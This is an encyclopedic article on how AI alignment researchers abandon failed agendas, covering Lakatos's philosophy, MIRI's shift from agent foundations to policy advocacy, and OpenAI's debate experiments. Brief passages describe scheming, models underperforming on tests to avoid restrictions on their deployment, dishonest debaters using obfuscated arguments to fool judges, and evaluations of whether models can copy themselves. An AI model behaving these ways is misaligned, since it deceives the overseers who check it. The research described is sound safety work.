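# Abandoning a Failed Alignment Agenda Without Leaving the Field

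## What it means for an alignment agenda to fail

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including in cases where nobody can check the result. Researchers have no agreed solution. They work on agendas, lines of research that each rest on a bet about which part of the problem matters and which methods will work on it. Many of these bets have gone badly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying the inside of language models, partly because a much simpler method had beaten them at detecting harmful requests. Whether such a result counts as a failure, and of what, depends on what the agenda was meant to achieve.

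### Alignment, agendas and theories of change

Definitions of alignment vary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the activity of creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. Its glossary adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. This emphasis matters because a model can behave as intended in every test without having the goals its developers wanted, and a good share of alignment research exists because of that gap.

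An alignment agenda has a stated goal, a family of methods, and a theory of change, which is an account of how the research is supposed to make AI safer. Suppose a team wants to detect lying by inspecting a model's internal workings. Its theory of change might be that the team builds a reliable lie detector, developers run it before releasing a model and hold back any model that fails, and fewer dangerous models reach the public as a result. The agenda can produce good science and still fail to reduce risk, because any one of these steps can fail. The detector may work in the laboratory but not on the next generation of models, or it may work on every model and developers may still release models that fail the test.

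### Looking inside a network

Current general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, known as weights. When a trained network receives an input, such as a sentence turned into numbers, each layer transforms the list of numbers that reaches it and passes a new list on. In the simplest kind of layer the calculation is

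h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W the layer's table of weights, b a list of constants and f a simple non-linear function. The numbers in h are the layer's activations. The weights normally stay fixed once training is over, while the activations change with every input, which makes them the natural place to look for what a model is doing with one particular sentence.

Anyone with access to a model can print out every activation, but the printout means nothing to a human reader. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reverse engineering in three steps: split the network into parts,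 propose what each part does, then test the proposal. When that paper was written, the field had not yet achieved most of its practical goals.

Part of the motive for this work is the possibility of scheming, in which a model behaves well under observation in order to pursue a different goal later. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines it more briefly as "covert misalignment", where misalignment means that a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. A competent schemer and an aligned model would produce the same test results, so behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish them. There is some experimental evidence for this concern, as researchers have found models that did worse on a test when a high score would have made their deployment less likely. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to such failures.

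Scheming also makes agendas hard to evaluate. The most dangerous scheming may appear only in future models, so researchers test their methods on stand-ins. When a method fails on a stand-in, its defenders can always reply that the stand-in was a poor one.

### Why agendas are seldom refuted

The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined replies of this kind. Karl Popper had held that scientists should give up a theory once observation contradicts it. Lakatos noticed that good scientists often keep such theories, and he thought they were frequently right to do so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he thought we should judge research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, which scientists surround with a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. Predictions follow only from the core and the belt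 together, so a false prediction means that something in one or the other is wrong, but not which part. Scientists by custom blame the belt.

Newton's physics is the standard example. The laws of motion and gravitation do not by themselves predict where any planet will be; astronomers also need the masses and positions of the bodies involved. When Mercury's orbit shifted in a way their calculations could not explain, they could suspect an unseen body rather than an error in the law of gravitation. They never found one, but they kept Newton's theory for decades, until Einstein's accounted for the shift. Lakatos defended their patience because the same programme had predicted the return of Halley's comet more precisely than any rival could have.

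Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing and its adherents spend their effort explaining the failures away.

Alignment agendas have a similar structure. The hard core of an interpretability agenda might be that a network's computations break down into parts a person can understand. The belt would include the particular tool, how the team trained it, and the layer and task the team chose. A bad result counts against all of these together. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which reports unfavourable comparisons for sparse autoencoders, grants that some future form of the tool might be useful even if current forms are not. That is fair, but one could say it after every bad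 result, so the record over several versions is better evidence than any single result.

One well-known weakness of the criterion is that a degenerating programme can recover. Lakatos encouraged a colleague who applied the label to research on environmental causes of differences in intelligence scores, but new data vindicated that research thirteen years later. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, turned this into a dilemma. If the criterion requires scientists to drop degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered. If it requires nothing, it is hard to distinguish from a policy of "anything goes". Lakatos answered that he was offering appraisal rather than advice, and that scientists could persist with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its record. The encyclopedia entry describes the dilemma as unsolved. A researcher deciding what to do next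 year would need the advice that Lakatos declined to give.

An interpretability programme could keep discovering true and surprising facts about networks, and so count as progressive, without giving any developer a usable check. Newton's astronomers did not face this complication. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues for judging such work both by how well its explanations explain and by what they enable people to do. That means evaluating an agenda's theory of change as well as its science.

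### Four kinds of disappointment

Sometimes a simple baseline works as well as the agenda's method. A baseline is the simplest existing method for a task, which a new method must beat to be worth using. For flagging harmful requests, it might be prompting (instructing a model in plain words to flag them) or fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* includes beating both on its checklist for researchers, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise call for practical tests against strong baselines. Even a tie counts against a new method if it needs more resources.

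How much a lost comparison should change anyone's mind depends on which method won. If plain prompting wins, interpretability as a whole looks less necessary for that task. If the winner is another tool that reads activations but needs fewer resources, only one technique has lost, and the wider field keeps some of the credit. Older successes may also count for less, since a good score on a task that turns out to be easy was never much evidence. A defender can object that prompting relies on the model's cooperation. Asking a model whether it is scheming is a poor way to detect scheming, even if prompting works well on harmful requests today. The objection has force, but the defender still has to provide a test where the new method works even though the model doesn't cooperate.

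Agendas that aim at a guarantee can run into trouble without any experiment. Suppose researchers want a training method that would produce an honest model whatever the network turned out to be like inside. A critic can refute a proposed method by describing one conceivable network for which it gives the wrong result. The researchers propose another method, the critic finds another counterexample, and after some years everyone is tired. But these failures don't prove that the next proposal would also fail.

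Lakatos had studied this pattern in mathematics before he turned to physics. Euler's formula states that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, counting both surfaces. One can abandon the formula or restrict it to solids without cavities. The restriction saves the formula but removes some of its content, and enough restrictions would make it true by definition. People can similarly add an assumption to an alignment proposal for each counterexample, until it covers only networks that nobody was worried about.

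A related danger is that an agenda can stay busy without getting closer to answering its original question. Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of starting with the question of how evidence supports scientific theories and ending with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap's programme kept solving problems, but more and more of them were ones it had created.

An agenda may also fail because it is too slow, even if it is going reasonably well. Its results help only if they arrive before the systems they are for, with enough time left for developers to adopt them. Judging this requires estimating both how long the agenda will take and when those systems will arrive. A researcher who comes to expect powerful AI in five years rather than thirty has a reason to drop a twenty-year programme in which nothing has gone wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global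 AI Safety Research Priorities* adds to the worry by warning that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* makes a similar point about problems that would remain even after alignment, such as the welfare of AI systems and permanent mass unemployment. It argues that these problems are nowhere near solved and may need solutions before AI far exceeds human ability, yet the usual answer is to do more research. Arguments from speed depend on forecasts, which may be wrong. If everyone abandons the slow programmes and powerful AI then arrives late, the field will have given up work it had time to do.

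Finally, the leaders of an agenda may lose confidence in it without any decisive result. Outsiders find this the hardest kind of disappointment to interpret. The leaders know about dead ends they never published, so their pessimism is evidence, but it may owe more to their view of AI companies or governments than to the research, and outsiders can't check. The pessimism can also spread to similar agendas. A reader commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, recalled that when the organisation behind one early agenda in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. The commenter thought the agenda's broad goals were essential to any serious attempt at alignment. If that is right, people dismissed a whole class of ideas that nobody had refuted because one group had lost confidence in its own prospects.

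### What researchers can do next

Researchers can always persist with a failing agenda, and Lakatos would allow it. Those who decide against it can either pivot or exit. A pivot means staying in the field but moving to a different agenda or to other work on AI risk. An exit means leaving work on AI risk altogether.

The smallest pivot keeps the goal and changes the method. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes one such move, from ambitious reverse engineering to tasks that researchers can measure on today's models. This response suits an agenda that has lost to a baseline, because the loss shows that another method works better but doesn't make the goal less important.

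Researchers can also keep their skills and change the goal. Someone who has spent three years learning to read activations might stop trying to explain whole networks and use most of that expertise to build monitors for one kind of misuse. The risk is that researchers choose problems because they suit their skills. *The Field of AI Alignment* makes this complaint about the whole field, claiming that most researchers work on easy problems rather than on likely bottlenecks to human survival. The essay assumes this rather than arguing for it, and concedes that many will disagree. An easy problem can still be important, but a team that pivots towards quick results should be able to explain how those results bear on the danger it set out to address.

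Some people make a larger move, leaving alignment research for other work on AI risk. In evaluation, they measure what models can do and how they behave, before or after release. In governance, they work on the laws, standards and company policies that determine what happens when a model fails such a test. These routes make most sense for people who thought their agenda would take too long, since a government or company can act on a warning before the scientific problem is solved. Both routes require new skills, so someone who was good at alignment theory may be mediocre at policy analysis.

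The remaining choice is to leave the field. Someone may leave because they think their own chance of reducing the danger is too small to justify years of work, even if they still believe the danger is real.

### Where staying shades into leaving

People disagree about whether a given job is a pivot or an exit, even though the distinction is clear in principle. Commercial work is the hard case. A safety team might, for example, begin selling software that monitors AI systems for misbehaviour. Its members can argue that customers now run their checks on real systems, a step in the theory of change that research papers seldom reach. A critic can answer that more reliable AI is easier to sell, so the product speeds up the development that worried the team. Customers will also pay to fix the faults they notice, so the work may neglect scheming AI, which is dangerous because its faults go unnoticed.

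The same dispute exists in alignment research inside AI companies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* limits its scope to research that makes AI more trustworthy, not just more powerful, which assumes that people can tell the difference. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of the field, argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research (work that makes models more able) has lost most of its meaning, because alignment researchers played a major part in advancing the most capable systems. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists "alignment research" that closely resembles work to maximise capabilities as one of the field's likely mistakes, and singles out attempts to build automated alignment researchers.

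If these critics are right, a researcher could stop working on AI risk without changing employer or job title. But an overlap in methods doesn't show whether they are right, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and more marketable. The disagreement is largely about whether a company would have built the same system a few months later without the safety team, and whether the team changed how the company built it.

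## MIRI: from mathematical research to public advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment, and it has changed course several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that he had been completely wrong. According to its January strategy update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, spent about 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk, and made mathematical research its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it added a second, mostly private research programme. Its leaders had lost hope in that programme by the end of 2020, and since 2023 MIRI has put policy and public communication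 ahead of research.

### Agent foundations

MIRI called its early research "agent foundations". Its researchers tried to work out what it would mean for any system, whatever its design, to reason well and pursue a goal reliably. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* summarises the first agenda and explains that MIRI started so early because it thought researchers could already do theoretical work that would make smarter-than-human systems easier to align later.

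One group of problems concerns embedded agency. Textbook models treat an agent as separate from its environment, with a fixed channel between them. This works for a chess program, whose world is a board, but not for a machine that reasons about the world containing its own hardware. Such a machine is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It also has to predict its own future decisions, and its parts may work against each other.

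Logical uncertainty is a related problem. Suppose a program has to bet on whether some very distant digit of π is a 7. The answer follows from the definition of π, but the program has no time to compute it, and a sensible bet would treat the chance as about 1 in 10. Ordinary probability theory forbids this. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A reasoner who is certain of the axioms of mathematics must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them:

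P(φ) = 1 for every provable statement φ.

The rule requires the reasoner to already know every theorem. In 2016 MIRI researchers proposed a weaker standard, logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false. The prices are acceptable if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 0.3 for distant digits, a simple program could make unlimited profits by repeatedly selling shares, so the prices have to settle near 0.1 until someone computes the digits.

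Nobody uses this research to build AI systems, and MIRI never expected anyone to. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that the gain was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. His example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can handle using concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI's theory of change was that future AI developers would inherit clear concepts in the same way and so see the alignment problem properly. The theory is coherent but hard to check along the way. Soares conceded that for the time being outsiders would have to judge the progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

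### The private programme

In 2017, MIRI began new research that pursued the same goal with software. Soares described three themes. The first was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. MIRI thought that systems trained this way would be too opaque to align, and it wanted an equally general method that was transparent by design. The second was to find parts of thinking that people could build in a fully understandable way. The third was to run computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tested that way. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

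The new directions were easier to staff than agent foundations, which had needed a rare kind of mathematician. Soares believed that good engineers could make research progress on them. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three new research staff, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and forecast more hires. Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon".

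Little more is public, because MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares used two examples to explain the worry that publishing might speed up AI. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the upper and lower bounds of a calculation, makes results more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it could not have this effect. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that do. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would resemble. Soares added that researchers who worried about this tended to avoid promising lines of thought, and reported thinking more freely in closed sessions.

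He also expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise money, it would help other researchers less, and it would get less scientific feedback from outside. He still expected "a significant net speed-up to our research progress".

### Giving up in December 2020

In December 2019 MIRI (2019) told donors that their support had helped it double its alignment research team in two years. That month it also reported steady progress on the new research, but admitted disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares announced that the part of the research he had been most excited about, the search for a foundation other than gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

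So two people made this judgement, and no published result supported it. Soares did not know whether the problem was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. In Lakatos's terms, he could not tell whether the hard core or the protective belt had failed. He favoured dropping the work partly because he thought the field had a deadline, so a team making slow enough progress would do better to switch to a project with a real chance of shaping the first powerful systems. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, but trying to rescue it would have taken time from looking for something better.

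Some of the staff who had worked on these directions left MIRI because it was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the programme, and others turned to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the change as a scaling back rather than a closure. Meanwhile, public work on agent foundations continued. That year, Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a model of agency that does not assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and Vanessa Kosoy was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner considers.

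MIRI's leaders were disappointed with their own work but thought no better of the alternatives, and they did not join anyone else's agenda. They expected their next directions to look unlike anything popular outside MIRI. Pivoting within alignment research was difficult because they had ruled out most of the other options. During 2021 and 2022 they looked for new plans, supported research on a smaller scale and wrote up their bleak general views. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he did not "see a way out through hard work alone".

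### One team's year

While the leadership was looking for a plan, Soares agreed to oversee a small team of junior researchers. The fullest account is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023), a dialogue in which two interviewers question Kwa and several teammates add their own recollections. The team began in September 2022 with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 and Jeremy Gillen in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than about a year and a half of research experience.

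According to Soares, Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his own time. They settled on an arrangement in which the team talked to Soares for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

Their first topic was the "sharp left turn", Soares's hypothesis that at some point an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not. The team asked how existing alignment proposals would fail if this happened. They then moved towards the more basic question of how an idealised goal-directed mind would think. Barnett recalled that Soares later seemed to regard this as the goal from the beginning, but Barnett remembered it differently. Kwa said that for most of the year they would take up a problem, find it intractable or irrelevant, and drop it after a few days to a few months.

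Gillen described one of the better episodes, in which he wanted to model an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal referred to. He started with a Bayes net, a diagram showing how the probability of each variable depends on others. The agent could, at least sometimes, replace part of the diagram with a more detailed version without changing the variables in its goal. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which raised further problems. After several rounds of repairs, the pair had rediscovered the motivation for some of MIRI's older work, including logical induction. Gillen thought he had learned a great deal, but said the exercise produced no insight that was new to other people.

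Kwa had a worse time. He asked for concrete problems, and he and Soares came up with two side projects. One was to get a transparent system to solve Winograd schemas, puzzles in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Kwa worked on the projects for some months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been excited about either. Soares remembered saying at the time that he did not see how such projects would help, but that Kwa should follow his curiosity. Kwa went part-time in March 2023. Barnett thought the team had lost months to work Soares did not find promising, and that by June, when they understood what he wanted, it was too late.

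The project ended in September 2023. Kwa blamed a shortage of concrete problems and an unclear theory of change, which left the team with almost no way of knowing whether it was making progress. He attributed these problems to the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with Soares. Gillen called his experience strongly positive and found the mentoring in the last months invaluable, but he still judged the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

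Secrecy also hampered the team. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from them because he thought they were close to ideas that could make AI more capable. The team felt it had to work out which of its ideas came from his before sharing anything outside, so it shared little. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher who had moved to Redwood Research, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner had he heard them earlier. The most important problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to be likely.

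In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa roughly estimated the risk that Soares's way of thinking would spread to AI companies and help them build more capable AI. He gave a 15% chance that it was useful for this. If it was, he gave a 15% chance that it would spread if the team was careful and 50% if the team talked to many people, for an overall risk of about 2% to 7.5%. Earlier he would have put the chance that it was useful at 45%, which triples the overall risk. Soares replied that he had left decisions about sharing to Hebbar's judgement and had tried to tell the whole team so. If he is right, the team was stricter than its mentor required, and a clearer written agreement would have had no downside.

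Kwa left wanting to work on problems with better feedback. According to his staff page at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, he did interpretability research through the MATS training programme and then joined METR's technical staff. In between, he produced work that other people could check. His publication list at the research organisation FAR.AI, *Thomas Kwa*, includes InterpBench, a set of small language models with known internal mechanisms on which researchers can test interpretability methods. It also includes a mathematical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn high scores from a second model that predicts what people prefer. The paper shows that a standard safeguard against errors in those scores can fail if very large errors are common enough.

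His teammates were less ready to move on. In September 2023 Hebbar was still pursuing a research direction he had started in late June. Gillen planned to practise on similar problems, partly to find out whether he was good enough at them to continue. Barnett was working out what he believed, and wondered whether someone who accepted MIRI's view should leave technical work for communication and politics.

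### Policy first

By then MIRI was itself moving from research to advocacy. Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, became chief executive in October 2023, and in January 2024 he set out three objectives. The first was to increase the chance that major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was to explain to a broad audience how MIRI saw the danger. The third was research, which continued at a lower priority.

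Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected. It had also become more hopeful about a political solution. Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs in a *TIME* article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened a US Senate forum by asking the attendees, including Bourgon, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

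Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's long-term comparative advantage was research. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards based on sound measurements. She also thought that persuading AI companies and scientific advisers would achieve more than addressing the public.

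Part of what she asked for did happen. MIRI set up a technical governance team, which works on the technical side of regulation. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists a submission to the US Office of Management and Budget on how government should buy AI. The team later commented on a framework from four US senators and on draft documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By about May 2025 it had its own research agenda, which the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page lists as "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction".

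*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated that MIRI aimed to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. Among other projects, MIRI was considering a book, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This plan did not include the agent foundations researchers. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected its work to produce results soon enough. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus or letting it operate as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

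The researchers bore much of the burden. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had not secured funding. The decision process and then grant and job applications had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly, though he did not expect it to become his main income. A commenter on MIRI's newsletter, who was helping the research group find a legal home, had first drafted an open letter against the decision. After talking to the team, he came to think that the group would be better off in an organisation devoted to its research than in one whose leaders had no hope in that research.

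By December 2024, MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before, a member of its communications staff told Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also did some work in Washington, within the legal limits on lobbying by US charities. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that an extinction-scale catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research.

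### How good was the argument?

MIRI never claimed that its new plan would probably work. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. This argument requires estimating how likely technical research and policy work each are to succeed, and MIRI didn't give a number for either. Its evidence about politics mostly showed that the issue was getting attention. For example, a senator asked about the probability of doom, but that is still far from securing an enforceable treaty.

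In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for the arrival of human-level AI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Nine years is a short time for a theory that researchers had already worked on for ten. Still, human-level AI could arrive later than the median forecast, in which case slower research could be useful.

A second objection is that MIRI's failure is weak evidence about anyone else's agenda. The private programme tried to replace gradient descent, whereas most alignment researchers study systems that gradient descent produces, so its failure is no evidence that such systems cannot be understood or monitored. MIRI replies that it never based its pessimism about the field on its own results. It holds that most other researchers either work on something other than the main difficulty or make assumptions that remove it. Outsiders can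 check this claim, since the other agendas are public. Kwa's account gives one reason to doubt it. He had joined partly in case everyone else was neglecting certain dangers that Soares understood, but found that the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, was already working on them.

His experience also started an argument about theory in general. Kwa pointed to biology, where the mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that living things pass on digital information, but he got no further, and X-ray images then helped reveal the structure of DNA. A commenter, aysja, replied that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had predicted important features of the hereditary molecule from first principles, and that James Watson and Francis Crick had credited him with guiding their search. She added that neuroscience has collected ever finer data for a century and still lacks a theory for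 deciding which data matter. Kwa conceded part of this. The exchange suggests that one team's bad year is weak evidence against theory but better evidence against giving such problems to beginners.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. In 2018 Soares had counted lost feedback among the drawbacks of secrecy but judged that faster research would outweigh it. Two years later he gave slow progress as one of his reasons for stopping the research. The work might have gone no faster in the open, but outsiders could not see the promised benefit, and other researchers cannot learn from the failure because they do not know what MIRI tried. Kwa's team worked later and on other problems, so its experience is not direct evidence about the 2017 programme, but useful criticism did reach the team late for the reason Soares had foreseen. The policy still causes trouble with donors. A commenter on MIRI's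 2025 fundraiser asked for a list of its outputs and spending over several years, including at least the hours worked on any project too dangerous to describe.

One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update predicted that the organisation would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another, responding to the June newsletter, asked why MIRI wanted a pause but would stop supporting research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A commenter from MIRI replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The commenter personally thought that work did more good than harm.

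This reply rests on an unusual belief about what a pause is for. Soares and Yudkowsky think that people at their current level of intelligence should not try to align a superhuman system. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. Anyone who shares this view has little reason to keep a theory team going in the meantime, but letting the team go looks like a mistake to someone who expects ordinary researchers to work on alignment during the pause.

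## AI safety via debate: set aside and taken up again

While MIRI looked for a replacement for gradient descent, other researchers assumed companies would keep using it and looked for better ways to train the resulting systems. One of their best-known proposals is debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which has won. A team at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters and in 2020 reported a flaw they could not fix. The team's members moved on to other work, but one of them, Geoffrey Irving, kept returning to the theory. By 2026, several groups were training language models to debate.

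### Two debaters and a judge

Training models on human ratings stops working once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point out flaws a person would miss. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Training reinforces whatever wins, and because one system's win is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

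The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training should push both debaters towards it. In the paper's main example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide from this one line of argument, without seeing a full comparison of the two places, provided both debaters have chosen their strongest points.

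Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a large question by checking one small step. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half, and answers four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits that range, claiming one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob challenges 13–16, and she claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16, so she has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge, who until now has only checked that her numbers add up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. For the numbers up to a million, the procedure takes about twenty rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

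Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program H that has to finish in a reasonable time. On its own, H can solve only fairly easy problems. If an AI system supplies evidence, H can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice can win on question q if

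∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that she has some statement x for which H rules in her favour whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further turn adds another layer. With enough turns, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a board game of limited length is one example.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know at each stage which half contains the false count, because otherwise he can only guess.

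### Obfuscated arguments

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so OpenAI used people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of a team called "Reflection-Humans" in the second half of 2019. The team wanted non-expert evaluators to be able to get correct answers from experts. Irving had hired Beth Barnes, one of the team's main researchers. She had been a research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, according to the interview podcast AXRP (2021).

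In the later experiments, people debated physics problems in front of judges the team recruited online. A judge had to pass a short reasoning test but get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected for careful people who needed the debate. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop each one. For example, a debater could say something vague and later adopt whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. Since a person can't be copied, one solution was to have a teammate who had read only the earlier part answer the questions.

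Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* a problem that no rule change had fixed. A dishonest debater could often give a long argument containing an error that neither side could find. Suppose an argument depends on 100 steps all being true, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If the judge checks one step at random, there is a 99% chance that it will be true and the dishonest debater will appear to be right. Checking ten steps gives only a 10% chance of finding the error. The judge could instead distrust any long argument whose critic insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, but then a dishonest critic could defeat an honest argument with 100 true steps by making the same claim.

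These arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. She then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. She can defend each of them with the same trick, and after seven rounds she has 128 claims, only one of which is false.

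In the discussion below the post, Barnes said that the honest debater may struggle to show a judge that an argument is contrived, because an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check. Honest arguments were also long, with more than twenty claims each in even partial versions of two physics arguments. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident of a claim to side with the honest debater.

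Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only on a much smaller class of problems, known as MA. Roughly, these are problems for which the debater can write out a complete proof that a judge can check in a reasonable time, with some random sampling. They thought many important decisions had no such proof. But they allowed that debate might still work for robust arguments, which hold unless many steps are wrong. If an argument has 100 steps and fails only when at least 30 are false, ten random checks of a failed argument will find a false step about 98% of the time.

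Irving and others had seen years earlier that perfect play might require too much computation. The experiments added evidence, though only informal, that people could often exploit this in ordinary language. Barnes acknowledged that the team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the errors.

### Where the people went

Barnes and Christiano wrote that the next questions were probably better suited to machine-learning experiments or theory than to more debates between people, which was a reason to stop the human experiments. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on getting models to report what they know. In 2022 Barnes started a team there to test models for dangerous capabilities. The team checked whether early versions of GPT-4 and Claude could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers without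 human help. It became independent in late 2023 as METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

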